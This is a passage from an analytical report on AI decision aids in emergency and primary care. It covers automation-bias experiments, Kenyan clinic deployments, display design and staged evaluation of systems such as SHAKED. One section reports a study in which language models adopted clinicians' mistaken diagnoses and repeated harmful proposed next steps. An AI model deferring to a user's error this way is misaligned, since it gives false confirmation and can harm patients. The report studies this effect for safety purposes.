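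Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would have done. Participants could not see the patient or ask her questions, which is how a triage nurse would often discover that a forecast made no sense. The researchers also deliberately tested the AI at its best and worst, so the results show how a bad forecast affects a nurse's judgement but not how often nurses would encounter one.

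### Physicians given flawed diagnoses

Physicians who have studied the weaknesses of AI might do better. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

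Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The physician's first choice was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

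Only half the cases contained errors, so the fall in those cases was probably about twice the average fall. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still. If the physicians in the group exposed to errors did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they still put the right diagnosis first in more than half of the cases with errors.

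Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have misled the physicians. The trial cannot rule this out, because it compared right and wrong advice but gave both groups that advice from ChatGPT. Testing for automation bias would also require a comparison with advice that did not come from a machine.

Researchers could test this with another control group, which would receive the same recommendations, with the same errors, presented as a colleague's opinion. If those physicians also lost 14 points, a machine's mistakes would be no more persuasive than a person's. A further group given no advice would show whether flawed advice makes physicians do worse than they would alone.

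*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* comes close to this design. In it, intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug to raise blood pressure under four conditions: with no advice, with information from human peers, with an AI recommendation alone, and with an AI recommendation plus an explanation. A version in which the peers and the AI recommended the same wrong doses would test the objection directly.

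The objection is reasonable, but it concerns the cause of the errors more than the danger. A decision aid gives hospital staff a new source of mistakes, even if they would have believed a colleague just as readily. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, because teaching clinicians to be wary of machines will achieve little if they tend to accept any plausible statement.

An earlier experiment did measure how clinicians performed alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes the study, led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and published in JAMA in December 2023. Clinicians in 13 American states reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without help, then further cases with predictions from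 either a standard AI model or one that the researchers had deliberately biased.

| Help from AI | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

Clinicians did worse with the biased model than with no model. Adding explanations regained about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that patients' demographics could bias an AI model, though more clinicians may know this now.

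These figures also give a rough estimate of how often a tool can go wrong before it does more harm than good. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. A tool that behaved like the standard model for 80% of patients and like the biased one for 20% would leave average accuracy almost unchanged, since 0.8 × 2.9 and 0.2 × 11.3 are both about 2.3. A tool that went wrong less often would help on average, even if clinicians missed many of its errors, though it would still harm some patients while helping others.

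Experience gives clinicians some protection against the machine's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
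|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Morey and colleagues, however, write that neither years of practice nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. An emergency department would therefore be unwise to assume that its senior nurses will catch errors that junior nurses miss.

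### Harmful and helpful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, provides evidence from ordinary practice. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe, see most of the patients. In 2024 Penda added GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to its electronic records. Clinicians could press a button to get advice on diagnosis, tests and treatment.

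In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used the system. Its advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them. In 115 consultations (7.8%), the advice included something potentially harmful, most often an inappropriate drug or a failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis. Clinicians acted on the potentially harmful advice, at least in part, in 67 of those 115 consultations (58%).

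Clinicians made less use of the software's good advice. Their own first notes contained a safety concern in 547 consultations, and the software helped to remove or reduce the risk in 118, which Agweyu and colleagues put at 22% of the occasions when it offered beneficial advice. In 362 consultations, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance.

Much of the gap between 58% and 22% may reflect a general reluctance to revise a plan, rather than a preference for bad advice over good. In 62% of consultations, clinicians changed nothing after reading the advice. The researchers re-examined the cases they had classed as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the software endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changes nothing counts as following harmful advice. If the software had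 advised against the treatment, the same clinician would have counted as ignoring helpful advice.

That would still be a failure of checking, because it reduces two checks to one, as in the experiments. But in the experiments the machine introduced an error that the clinician might not have made, while in many of the Kenyan cases the clinician made the error and the machine failed to correct it.

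The study has other limits. It had no comparison group, and one reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. However, later checks found that none of the harmful advice had led to a bad outcome for a patient.

*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that users rated 31% of the tool's responses during an overlapping eight-month period, and that 99.5% of those ratings were positive. If about 8% of responses contained something harmful, clinicians either rated most of these positively or did not rate them. The comparison is loose because a rating may reflect how useful a response was overall, and the physicians' review covered only the longest of the four kinds of response that clinicians could request. Still, a hospital should not treat user satisfaction as evidence that a tool makes few mistakes.

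Clinicians also tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar, according to Obong’o and colleagues. The tool therefore had little chance to correct a clinician who was confident but wrong. Penda's next version worked without a button press, reading each record as the clinician wrote it and showing a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

### A randomised trial of the same tool

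In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested this version in a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

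Treatment failed for 2.2% of the patients whose clinician had the software and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the software, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Clinicians with the software wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

The trial also found no sign that the software was dangerous. There were 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths across both groups, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the software. This is reassuring about routine primary care, where most people recover anyway. It is much weaker evidence of safety in emergency triage, because the trial excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral and was too small to detect rare harms.

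A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the software's red signals and judged its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinicians' decision unjustified in 716 cases.

At most 82 of those 716 decisions involved neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 involved advice that the panel considered sound. Even if clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 of these, they wrongly ignored or only partly followed a sound warning in at least 439. In these clinics, this error was much more common than accepting a bad warning.

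*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that looked for direct signs that physicians had copied the chatbot. A classification program used to identify, from physicians' notes, which physicians had received the chatbot's help did little better than chance. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot had written. But the result could also mean that physicians paid the chatbot little attention, and it does not show how they would have treated a serious error.

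### How close the studies come to a triage desk

Few of these studies resemble emergency work. The studies that clearly measured how clinicians respond to wrong advice used written cases or old records, and those with real patients took place in outpatient clinics.

| Study | Cases | Time pressure | How often the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morey and colleagues | Old intensive care records | No patients waiting | Ranged from accurate to very misleading by design |
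| Qazi and colleagues | Written cases | 75 minutes for six cases | Half the cases in one group |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Written cases with X-rays | No patients waiting | Set by the researchers |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Mammograms | No patients waiting | 12 of the last 40 |
| Agweyu and colleagues, record review | Real patients | Ordinary clinic work | 7.8% of responses potentially harmful |
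| Agweyu and colleagues, trial | Real patients | Ordinary clinic work, typically 11 minutes a visit | 4.2% of reviewed red signals |

Even the Kenyan clinicians had more time than many triage nurses. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a study of Chinese nurses, reports that a triage nurse has three to five minutes to take in a patient's complaint, vital signs and history and choose a category.

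The AI's high error rates in the experiments could distort the results in either direction. A physician who notices one absurd recommendation may read the next more carefully, but a triage nurse with reliable software rarely sees an obvious error that would put her on guard. The experiments may therefore underestimate how likely a clinician is to miss a given error, even though they greatly exaggerate how many errors she will face.

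Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients, so they have to wait for the software to make its own mistakes and then ask experts what the right advice would have been. The experts sometimes disagree, and finding rare errors requires thousands of records, which is partly why the evidence from practice is less precise.

### Accepting and overriding a suggested level

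The most direct evidence would come from studies in which triage nurses record their own acuity rating, see the software's suggestion and then decide whether to change their rating. Research on triage tools often measures something else. *An Integrative Review of Automation Integration in Emergency Nursing Practice* cites studies in which AI recommendations agreed with expert nurses 76% to 92% of the time. This agreement does not show that nurses accepted the recommendations, since they may have reached the same rating on their own. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* surveyed nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments about their intention to use an AI triage system that they had already used for at least three months.

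In the Yale evaluation of TriageGO, Levin and colleagues found that the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose by 11.5 percentage points after the software was introduced. If the mix of patients stayed the same, nurses gave at least that share of visits a different level than they would have before. This is indirect evidence that nurses followed the software often enough to change how the departments sorted patients, but it cannot show whether they rejected its mistakes.

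An override rate would not show whether nurses catch the software's errors. If nurses override 5% of suggestions, the tool could be excellent, or the nurses could be accepting its suggestions without thinking. To tell which, researchers need to know who was right each time the nurse and the software disagreed.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports on ear specialists and trainees who diagnosed images before and after seeing the software's answer. Their initial diagnosis differed from the software's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to its answer in 395 of those (79%). Professors switched less often (66%) than senior residents (84%) or junior residents (80%).

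Most of the switches were wise. The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where clinicians accepted the software's answer, but only 32% of those where they rejected it. When a tool is this accurate, overriding it is usually a mistake, so a low override rate can be a good sign.

In the same figures, when the clinician was right and the software was wrong, clinicians switched to a wrong diagnosis in 13 cases and kept their correct one in at most 33. They therefore abandoned a correct answer at least 28% of the time (13 of 46 cases). They did better than the mammogram readers, perhaps because the ear clinicians had already committed to a diagnosis. They were also judging still images, without a waiting room full of patients.

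Some nurses cannot correct the software even when they notice an error. Advisory Board (2024) reports a survey of nurses at facilities where automated systems predict patients' outcomes, risk of complications or discharge needs. Of these nurses, 40% said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. They can still phone a doctor about a wrong score, but it stays in the record, where other staff can see it.

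### Whether routine use weakens the skill

To catch an error, a clinician has to be able to do the task without the machine. The best-known evidence that routine use of AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. A study published in 2025 found that doctors had become worse at detecting growths without the software after they got used to working with it.

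*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later study from Norway, cites this finding but stresses that there is little evidence on whether doctors gain or lose skill over time. A decline after the software is introduced could also have causes other than the software.

Learners may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists, some trained with AI and others without it. Those trained with AI later did better on measures of quality when they worked independently. With only six people, the difference could easily reflect individual talent. Still, the two findings are compatible. Beginners may learn what a polyp looks like from the software's marks, while experts, who already know, may search less carefully because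 the software is searching too.

Triage differs from colonoscopy in ways that make the risk hard to judge. A triage nurse still examines every patient herself, so the skill she may lose is weighing the findings and choosing a level, particularly if the software always suggests one first. She also gets less feedback than a doctor who removes a growth and can learn from the laboratory what it was. She seldom learns what happened to a patient she rated as level 4. A new nurse may therefore treat the software's level as the correct answer and learn its mistakes.

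Good results with the software could hide such a gap. In a Scientific American article on AI and skills, Crowston, who studies how programmers learn with generative AI, describes people who perform well because they are "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing their own. In an emergency department, the lack of skill would show when the system failed or when a patient had an illness the model handled badly.

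The colonoscopy finding applies more closely to early warning systems on wards and in waiting rooms, where the software searches for signs that staff would otherwise have to spot themselves. A nurse who relies on alerts may get less practice at recognising the small changes that show a patient is getting worse.

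## Whether display, order and training keep judgement independent

Many researchers who study how people use software take a third view of decision aids, that neither relief nor complacency is inevitable. The same model may improve or damage a nurse's judgement depending on what it shows her, when she sees it and what she has to do in response. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* makes this argument about sepsis, calling for AI that fits into the way clinicians already reason and work instead of being a separate tool.

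The best evidence for this view is that presentation alone can change how well clinicians perform. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, who gave radiologists a language model's advice in different formats. The radiologists did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Timing may matter as much. Doctors in the MARS-ED trial saw an accurate risk score only after making a plan, and they hardly ever acted on it.

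Design could also explain why findings on decision aids are so inconsistent. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies to find out why AI improves clinicians' decisions only in some cases. In one study, clinicians agreed with the AI more often when it told them what to do than when it described the situation neutrally.

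There is stronger evidence that design matters than that any particular design reliably works. Explanations are the most studied remedy. Of the 13 studies in the review that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

### A display for the trauma room

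Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compared two displays under time pressure. The 35 participants were surgeons, emergency clinicians and critical care doctors from six American health systems. Each worked online through 12 cases based on one hospital's records of injured children, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical procedure. A recorded voice described each case for 73 to 108 seconds, giving the information in the order a trauma team would hear it. Participants then had 30 seconds to finish.

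For three of the cases, participants had no AI. For another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each treatment once the description ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. Participants knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

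| | Correct, if settled during the description | Correct, if settled afterwards | Odds of a correct decision compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% | |
| Summary of findings | 55% | 65% | 1.26 times (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Summary and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 times (1.21 to 2.70) |

Only the display with recommendations did clearly better than no AI, although the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. Neither display detectably changed how long participants took.

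However, the recommendation can't explain the whole improvement. Answers that participants settled during the description, before any recommendation appeared, were also more accurate in the third group. Part of this difference comes from how the answers were sorted, because wrong answers that participants later corrected were counted in the other column. But only 16 of the 408 decisions in that group changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared, which is about 4 percentage points. Chance or differences between the cases may account for some of the rest.

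Participants also decided early. They gave about half of their first answers before hearing the results of the physical examination, and in a third of the decisions with recommendations they moved on before the recommendation appeared. The same difficulty would arise with a real trauma team. A system that waits for all the findings may advise people who have already decided, while one that advises earlier has less information and will make more mistakes.

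Wrong recommendations seem to have caused few errors. Participants received a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and still answered correctly in 36 of them. They had already chosen 26 of the 34 wrong answers before the recommendation appeared, so it can have caused at most eight. This is more encouraging than Morey's experiment, in which misleading forecasts badly distorted nurses' judgement. A plausible reason is that the advice came late. But 71 decisions is a small sample, and the participants were trained to decide about exactly these treatments.

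Eighteen participants said they had considered the AI's recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician valued a conflicting recommendation even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon, who trusted colleagues because their training was familiar but knew nothing comparable about the AI, found such conflicts "discomfiting". Others thought the advice lacked nuance, or worried that overriding it could cause distrust in the team or legal trouble. A surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" with a real patient.

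Few participants had such concerns about the summary, which they saw as fairly objective. They may be wrong, since a summary can mislead by highlighting the wrong finding or omitting something nobody has measured yet. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that displays also show what information is missing.

### Judging first or seeing the AI first

The simplest way to protect independent judgement is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In the trauma experiment, when participants had first chosen correctly, they abandoned their answer after a wrong recommendation in only 2 of 31 decisions. When they had first chosen wrongly, they changed their answer after a correct recommendation in only 15 of 66. Committing first seems to have made participants more likely to keep their answers, whether right or wrong.

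Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies in which deciding first made people less willing to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. In one of them, *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read images with the AI's findings either visible from the start or hidden until they had made a provisional decision.

Xu and colleagues tested an AI skin-diagnosis tool on nearly 800 people, including primary care physicians, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI), reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, but that they deferred to the AI more if they saw its answer before forming their own.

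Deferring to the AI is harmful only if the AI is worse than the person. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after diagnosing a written case.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
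| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |

The differences between the two orders in overall score and in time could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone did at least as well as either group, so physicians generally gained by following it. Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial measured the disadvantage of independent judgement but had little chance of showing a benefit. The one study of order in the review by Jackson and colleagues also found better performance with the AI first.

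Time pressure strengthens the effect of whichever comes first, the AI's advice or the person's own answer. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had members of the public choose medicines for imaginary aliens by solving logic puzzles. Under time pressure, those who saw the AI's recommendation at the start answered faster than the others but accepted more of its mistakes. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two further experiments that fit this pattern. With more time, people who had seen a wrong prediction at the start moved further away from it, and people who had first answered for themselves became more willing to accept the AI's advice.

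By a rough calculation, judging first could be worth the time at a triage desk. If it adds 20 seconds per patient and a nurse sees 50 patients a shift, one of them critically ill, it takes her about 17 extra minutes a shift. In the earlier invented example, nurses who copied the software missed 10% of critical patients, while independent nurses and the software together missed 2%. At those rates, judging first would catch one extra critically ill patient every 12 or 13 shifts, for about three and a half hours of nursing time. The added time may be less, because a nurse has to choose a level anyway, but the extra overtriage would increase it.

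The calculation assumes somebody acts whenever the software rates a patient as more urgent than the nurse does. If nurses usually keep their first answer, as the trauma participants did, most of the benefit disappears. A department that asks nurses to judge first also needs a rule for disagreements, such as a quick look by a second nurse. *Who Does What?*, which classifies the roles people give language models, warns that measures to make people think harder have sometimes worsened automation bias.

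### When the software copies the clinician

When physicians judge first, a language model that sees their answers can also lose its independence. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but found signs that it was following those answers anyway.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect with 61 difficult published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed each case alone, then again after reading a clinician's opinion. With an expert's opinion, the share of answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the expert's rose from 65.8% to 93.5%.

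Some of this is useful, since an expert's opinion is good evidence. But when the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, 14 of the 21 model versions became significantly less likely to include it. GPT-4o included it 29.8 percentage points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro with more reasoning showed almost no drop. Models also repeated harmful next steps that the clinician had proposed. A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion may therefore see her own mistake repeated and take it as confirmation.

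The three models that were told the clinician was uncertain regained their lost accuracy. A hospital could also run the model before anyone enters an opinion. This is harder at triage because the nurse's note is one of the main inputs, and the nurse may already have had a diagnosis in mind when writing it.

### Where a confidence signal comes from

Another option is to tell clinicians which advice to be suspicious of. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. All the physicians had trained in using language models, for at least ten hours according to the trial's registration.

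Half of the participants saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light symbol. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

That is a substantial gain for a small change to the display. Qazi's earlier trial found a loss of 14 points from flawed advice, but the new trial had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show whether the signals recovered half of that loss or some other share. It also can't separate the effect of the reminder from that of the traffic light.

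It is unclear whether such a signal would work outside an experiment. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different developers. This method suits planted errors, because the other models are not especially likely to make the same mistake. Real errors may be harder to detect. All four models will lack any fact that the triage note omits, just as a nurse and a model do when both rely on the same note. The results of Lopez and colleagues suggest that several models may also follow a wrong diagnosis in the note.

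Errors are also much rarer in practice than in the trial. Suppose a traffic light turns red for 80% of wrong suggestions and 10% of correct ones. If half of the suggestions are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. If 5% are wrong, 1,000 suggestions produce 40 justified red lights and 95 unjustified ones, so only 30% are justified. Nurses might soon ignore the red lights. The other 10 wrong suggestions would get a green light, which could make them harder to catch than with no light. One study in the review by Jackson and colleagues found this danger with a display of the AI's certainty. The display improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI appeared highly certain.

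A hospital could instead base the signal on how often the software has been right about similar patients in the hospital's own records. The signal would then not depend on whether other models make the same mistake. However, it would work best for common complaints, because the records would contain few similar cases for patients with unusual illnesses.

### Pairing COMPOSER with a language model

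The developers of COMPOSER tried to remove doubtful alerts instead of marking them. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how they combined COMPOSER with a language model. If COMPOSER's risk score is 0.75 or above, the system alerts the nurse as before. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a separate calculation ranks the possible diagnoses. The system then sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

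In a test on live data from two emergency departments, the share of correct alerts rose from 25.1% with COMPOSER alone to 58.2%, while sensitivity stayed at 70.8%. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about one every hour and a half to one every six hours. But about 18% of the patients in the test had sepsis, so the share of correct alerts would be lower in a general waiting room. Label leakage is also a risk, because the notes may mention an infection only once a doctor suspects it.

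A May 2026 conference report, *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance*, compares clinicians' responses to alerts at two emergency departments before and after the model was added. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25% to 30% of alerts before the change and 18% to 22% after it. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but this difference could be due to chance.

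Fewer dismissals suggest that clinicians found the alerts more believable, which is a reasonable goal if constant false alarms lead them to stop looking at alerts. But a clinician can agree with an alert because it is right, because it is persuasive or because she already suspected an infection. According to the report, there were 2,539 alerts in the 20 months before the change and 1,978 in the eight months after it, so alerts per month nearly doubled. The new system may have been more precise without interrupting staff less often.

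### What training adds

There is only weak evidence that training clinicians to be sceptical of AI keeps their judgement independent. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it, and greater knowledge of AI had either no effect on their decisions or a harmful one. Training also did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's first trial.

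Clinical experience offers more protection. Experts tended to trust AI less than other clinicians did and, in two studies, were less likely to follow its mistakes. But they were also slower to accept good advice. Of 17 findings on who gained more from AI, nine showed similar gains for experts and non-experts, six larger gains for non-experts and two larger gains for experts.

Feedback may be more useful than general warnings, because it would teach a nurse when a particular tool fails. She could learn each month in which cases she had been right to disagree with the software. None of the 45 studies gave clinicians feedback on their performance, and only one followed how their use of AI changed over time.

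### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 29 used images or video. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that the problem goes beyond artificial surroundings. They object to the usual experiment, in which a clinician accepts or rejects an AI's answer, on four grounds:

- Clinicians can follow part of a recommendation, or let it influence them without adopting it.
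- An experiment may show the AI's answer at a convenient moment, whereas in a hospital it may arrive after the doctor has already placed the order.
- The AI's task may be only part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis might still prompt a test or an earlier follow-up that helps the patient.
- Clinicians may use the output for something else, such as explaining a decision to a colleague.

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, explored an alternative with six intensive care teams and 25 physicians. They broke AI displays into separate pieces of information, such as a patient's unusual features or what other doctors had done, and asked physicians to think aloud while treating sepsis cases. Some pieces, for example, helped physicians resolve contradictory findings, while others led them to consider another treatment. An experiment that recorded only whether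 physicians accepted a recommendation would miss these effects.

It is sometimes debatable whether advice is wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, acknowledges that there may be no agreed correct dose of fluids or drugs for a patient with sepsis. The study therefore used recommendations that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and an independent panel checked them. This makes the experiment fairer, but it also makes the errors more obvious than many real ones.

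The objection is strongest for treatment decisions, which have many parts and can change by the hour. It is weaker for the acuity level, because a triage nurse has to enter a single number that determines how long the patient may wait. If the nurse accepts a mistaken level 4 for the woman with the cough, the woman moves down the queue whatever else the nurse was thinking. But the nurse might also ask a colleague to recheck the woman's breathing in 20 minutes. A study that measured only the level would count this as a failure, although the second check could catch the deterioration in time.

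## How these systems are tested and regulated for emergencies

Developers test a decision aid in stages, each closer to ordinary care than the last. Software that ranks old records well may receive incomplete data on a live ward, and doctors may stop opening it even if it works on live data. Regulators decide how much of this evidence a company must produce before it can sell the product.

### Old records and silent trials

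Developers usually begin by running the software on past records of patients whose outcomes they already know. This costs little, endangers nobody and can cover many patients. Nedos and colleagues tested their language models this way. Such a study can show how well a model ranks patients and which groups it ranks wrongly. But a stored record may be tidier than the one the nurse saw, because somebody may have later corrected the main complaint or filled in a missing blood pressure.

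A silent trial removes that advantage by running the software on live patients and hiding its output from clinicians. It reveals practical faults, such as laboratory results that reach the software too late to be useful. Because clinicians work without the output, the trial also shows whether an alert would have come before they acted. It can't show whether they would have noticed the alert, believed it or done anything differently.

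A study in Riyadh, *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, came close to this design. Emergency physicians triaged patients as usual, and a research assistant then entered the same information into GPT-4. When the two disagreed, a consultant judged the case without knowing who had chosen which triage level. The consultant saw only the disagreements, so the study could not detect patients whose urgency both the physician and GPT-4 had underestimated. Those patients are in the most danger because neither check catches the error. GPT-4 is now an old model, but later studies could easily repeat this flaw in the method.

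### SHAKED's first four weeks

In the next stage, a small group of clinicians uses the software on real patients. DECIDE-AI, a guideline published by an international group of experts in 2022, lists what researchers should report about these early studies, including how users learned the system, how often they agreed with it, what errors occurred and whether the developers changed the software during the study. Because the guideline covers reporting, a study can follow it without showing that the system works.

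SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models, went through this stage at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. According to *Rambam-Developed AI System Identifies Hidden Medical Emergencies* (American Friends of Rambam, 2026), it reads each emergency patient's history, symptoms and test results, compares them with similar past cases, and suggests diagnoses and treatments. It also alerts doctors to patients who seemed stable at triage but could deteriorate quickly, and answers questions about a patient.

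The pilot study, *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), found that the department introduced SHAKED safely but that clinicians used it steadily less over the four weeks.

Neither old records nor a silent trial could have revealed that decline, because in both the software runs whether or not doctors choose to use it. Use may have fallen because doctors were curious at first and then found that SHAKED added little to what they already knew. Reading its answers may also have taken too long on a busy shift. Or doctors may have learned which patients it helped with and kept it for those, in which case the fall would be a good sign. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which patients the doctors stopped using it for.

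A short study also provides little evidence about rare harms. If the true risk of serious harm is p per patient, the chance of seeing no serious harm in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A pilot with 1,000 patients and no serious harm is still compatible with a risk of 3 in 1,000, which would mean 150 harmed patients a year in a department with 50,000 visits.

SHAKED's developers have made much stronger claims. In July 2026, a month before the paper appeared, they said that six months of use had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). These reductions are hard to reconcile with falling use, unless use recovered after the pilot. If doctors consulted SHAKED about one patient in four, and only those patients benefited, their admission times would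 have to fall by an average of four hours to lower the overall average by one. Its automatic alerts could help other patients too. But the six months ran from winter into summer, and an emergency department may move patients faster in summer even without new software.

The hospital's supporters also tell of a young woman who seemed to be having a stroke. SHAKED flagged her complex dental work from two weeks earlier, a specialist diagnosed inflamed gums, and she avoided an emergency brain scan. Such a tool could help in cases like hers, but a similar suggestion would be dangerous if a patient who had recently seen a dentist really was having a stroke. Only a systematic count of both kinds of case could show whether the suggestions do more good than harm.

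### Trials and the software that replaces them

A randomised trial is the best way to find out whether a system helps patients, because it captures the combined effect of every step between the system's output and the patient's outcome. The CONCERN trial could detect a fall in ward deaths without measuring how often doctors looked at the icon. For the same reason, if a trial's result is disappointing, researchers may not know which step failed.

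Trials are also slow compared with software updates. SEPTIC finished enrolling patients in April 2024, but its results have not yet been published. Epic released a second sepsis model, which works differently, after the first had been in use for only four years. A hospital may therefore have excellent evidence about a version it can no longer buy, and has to judge whether the new version is similar enough for the results to apply.

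### Why a working alarm looks inaccurate

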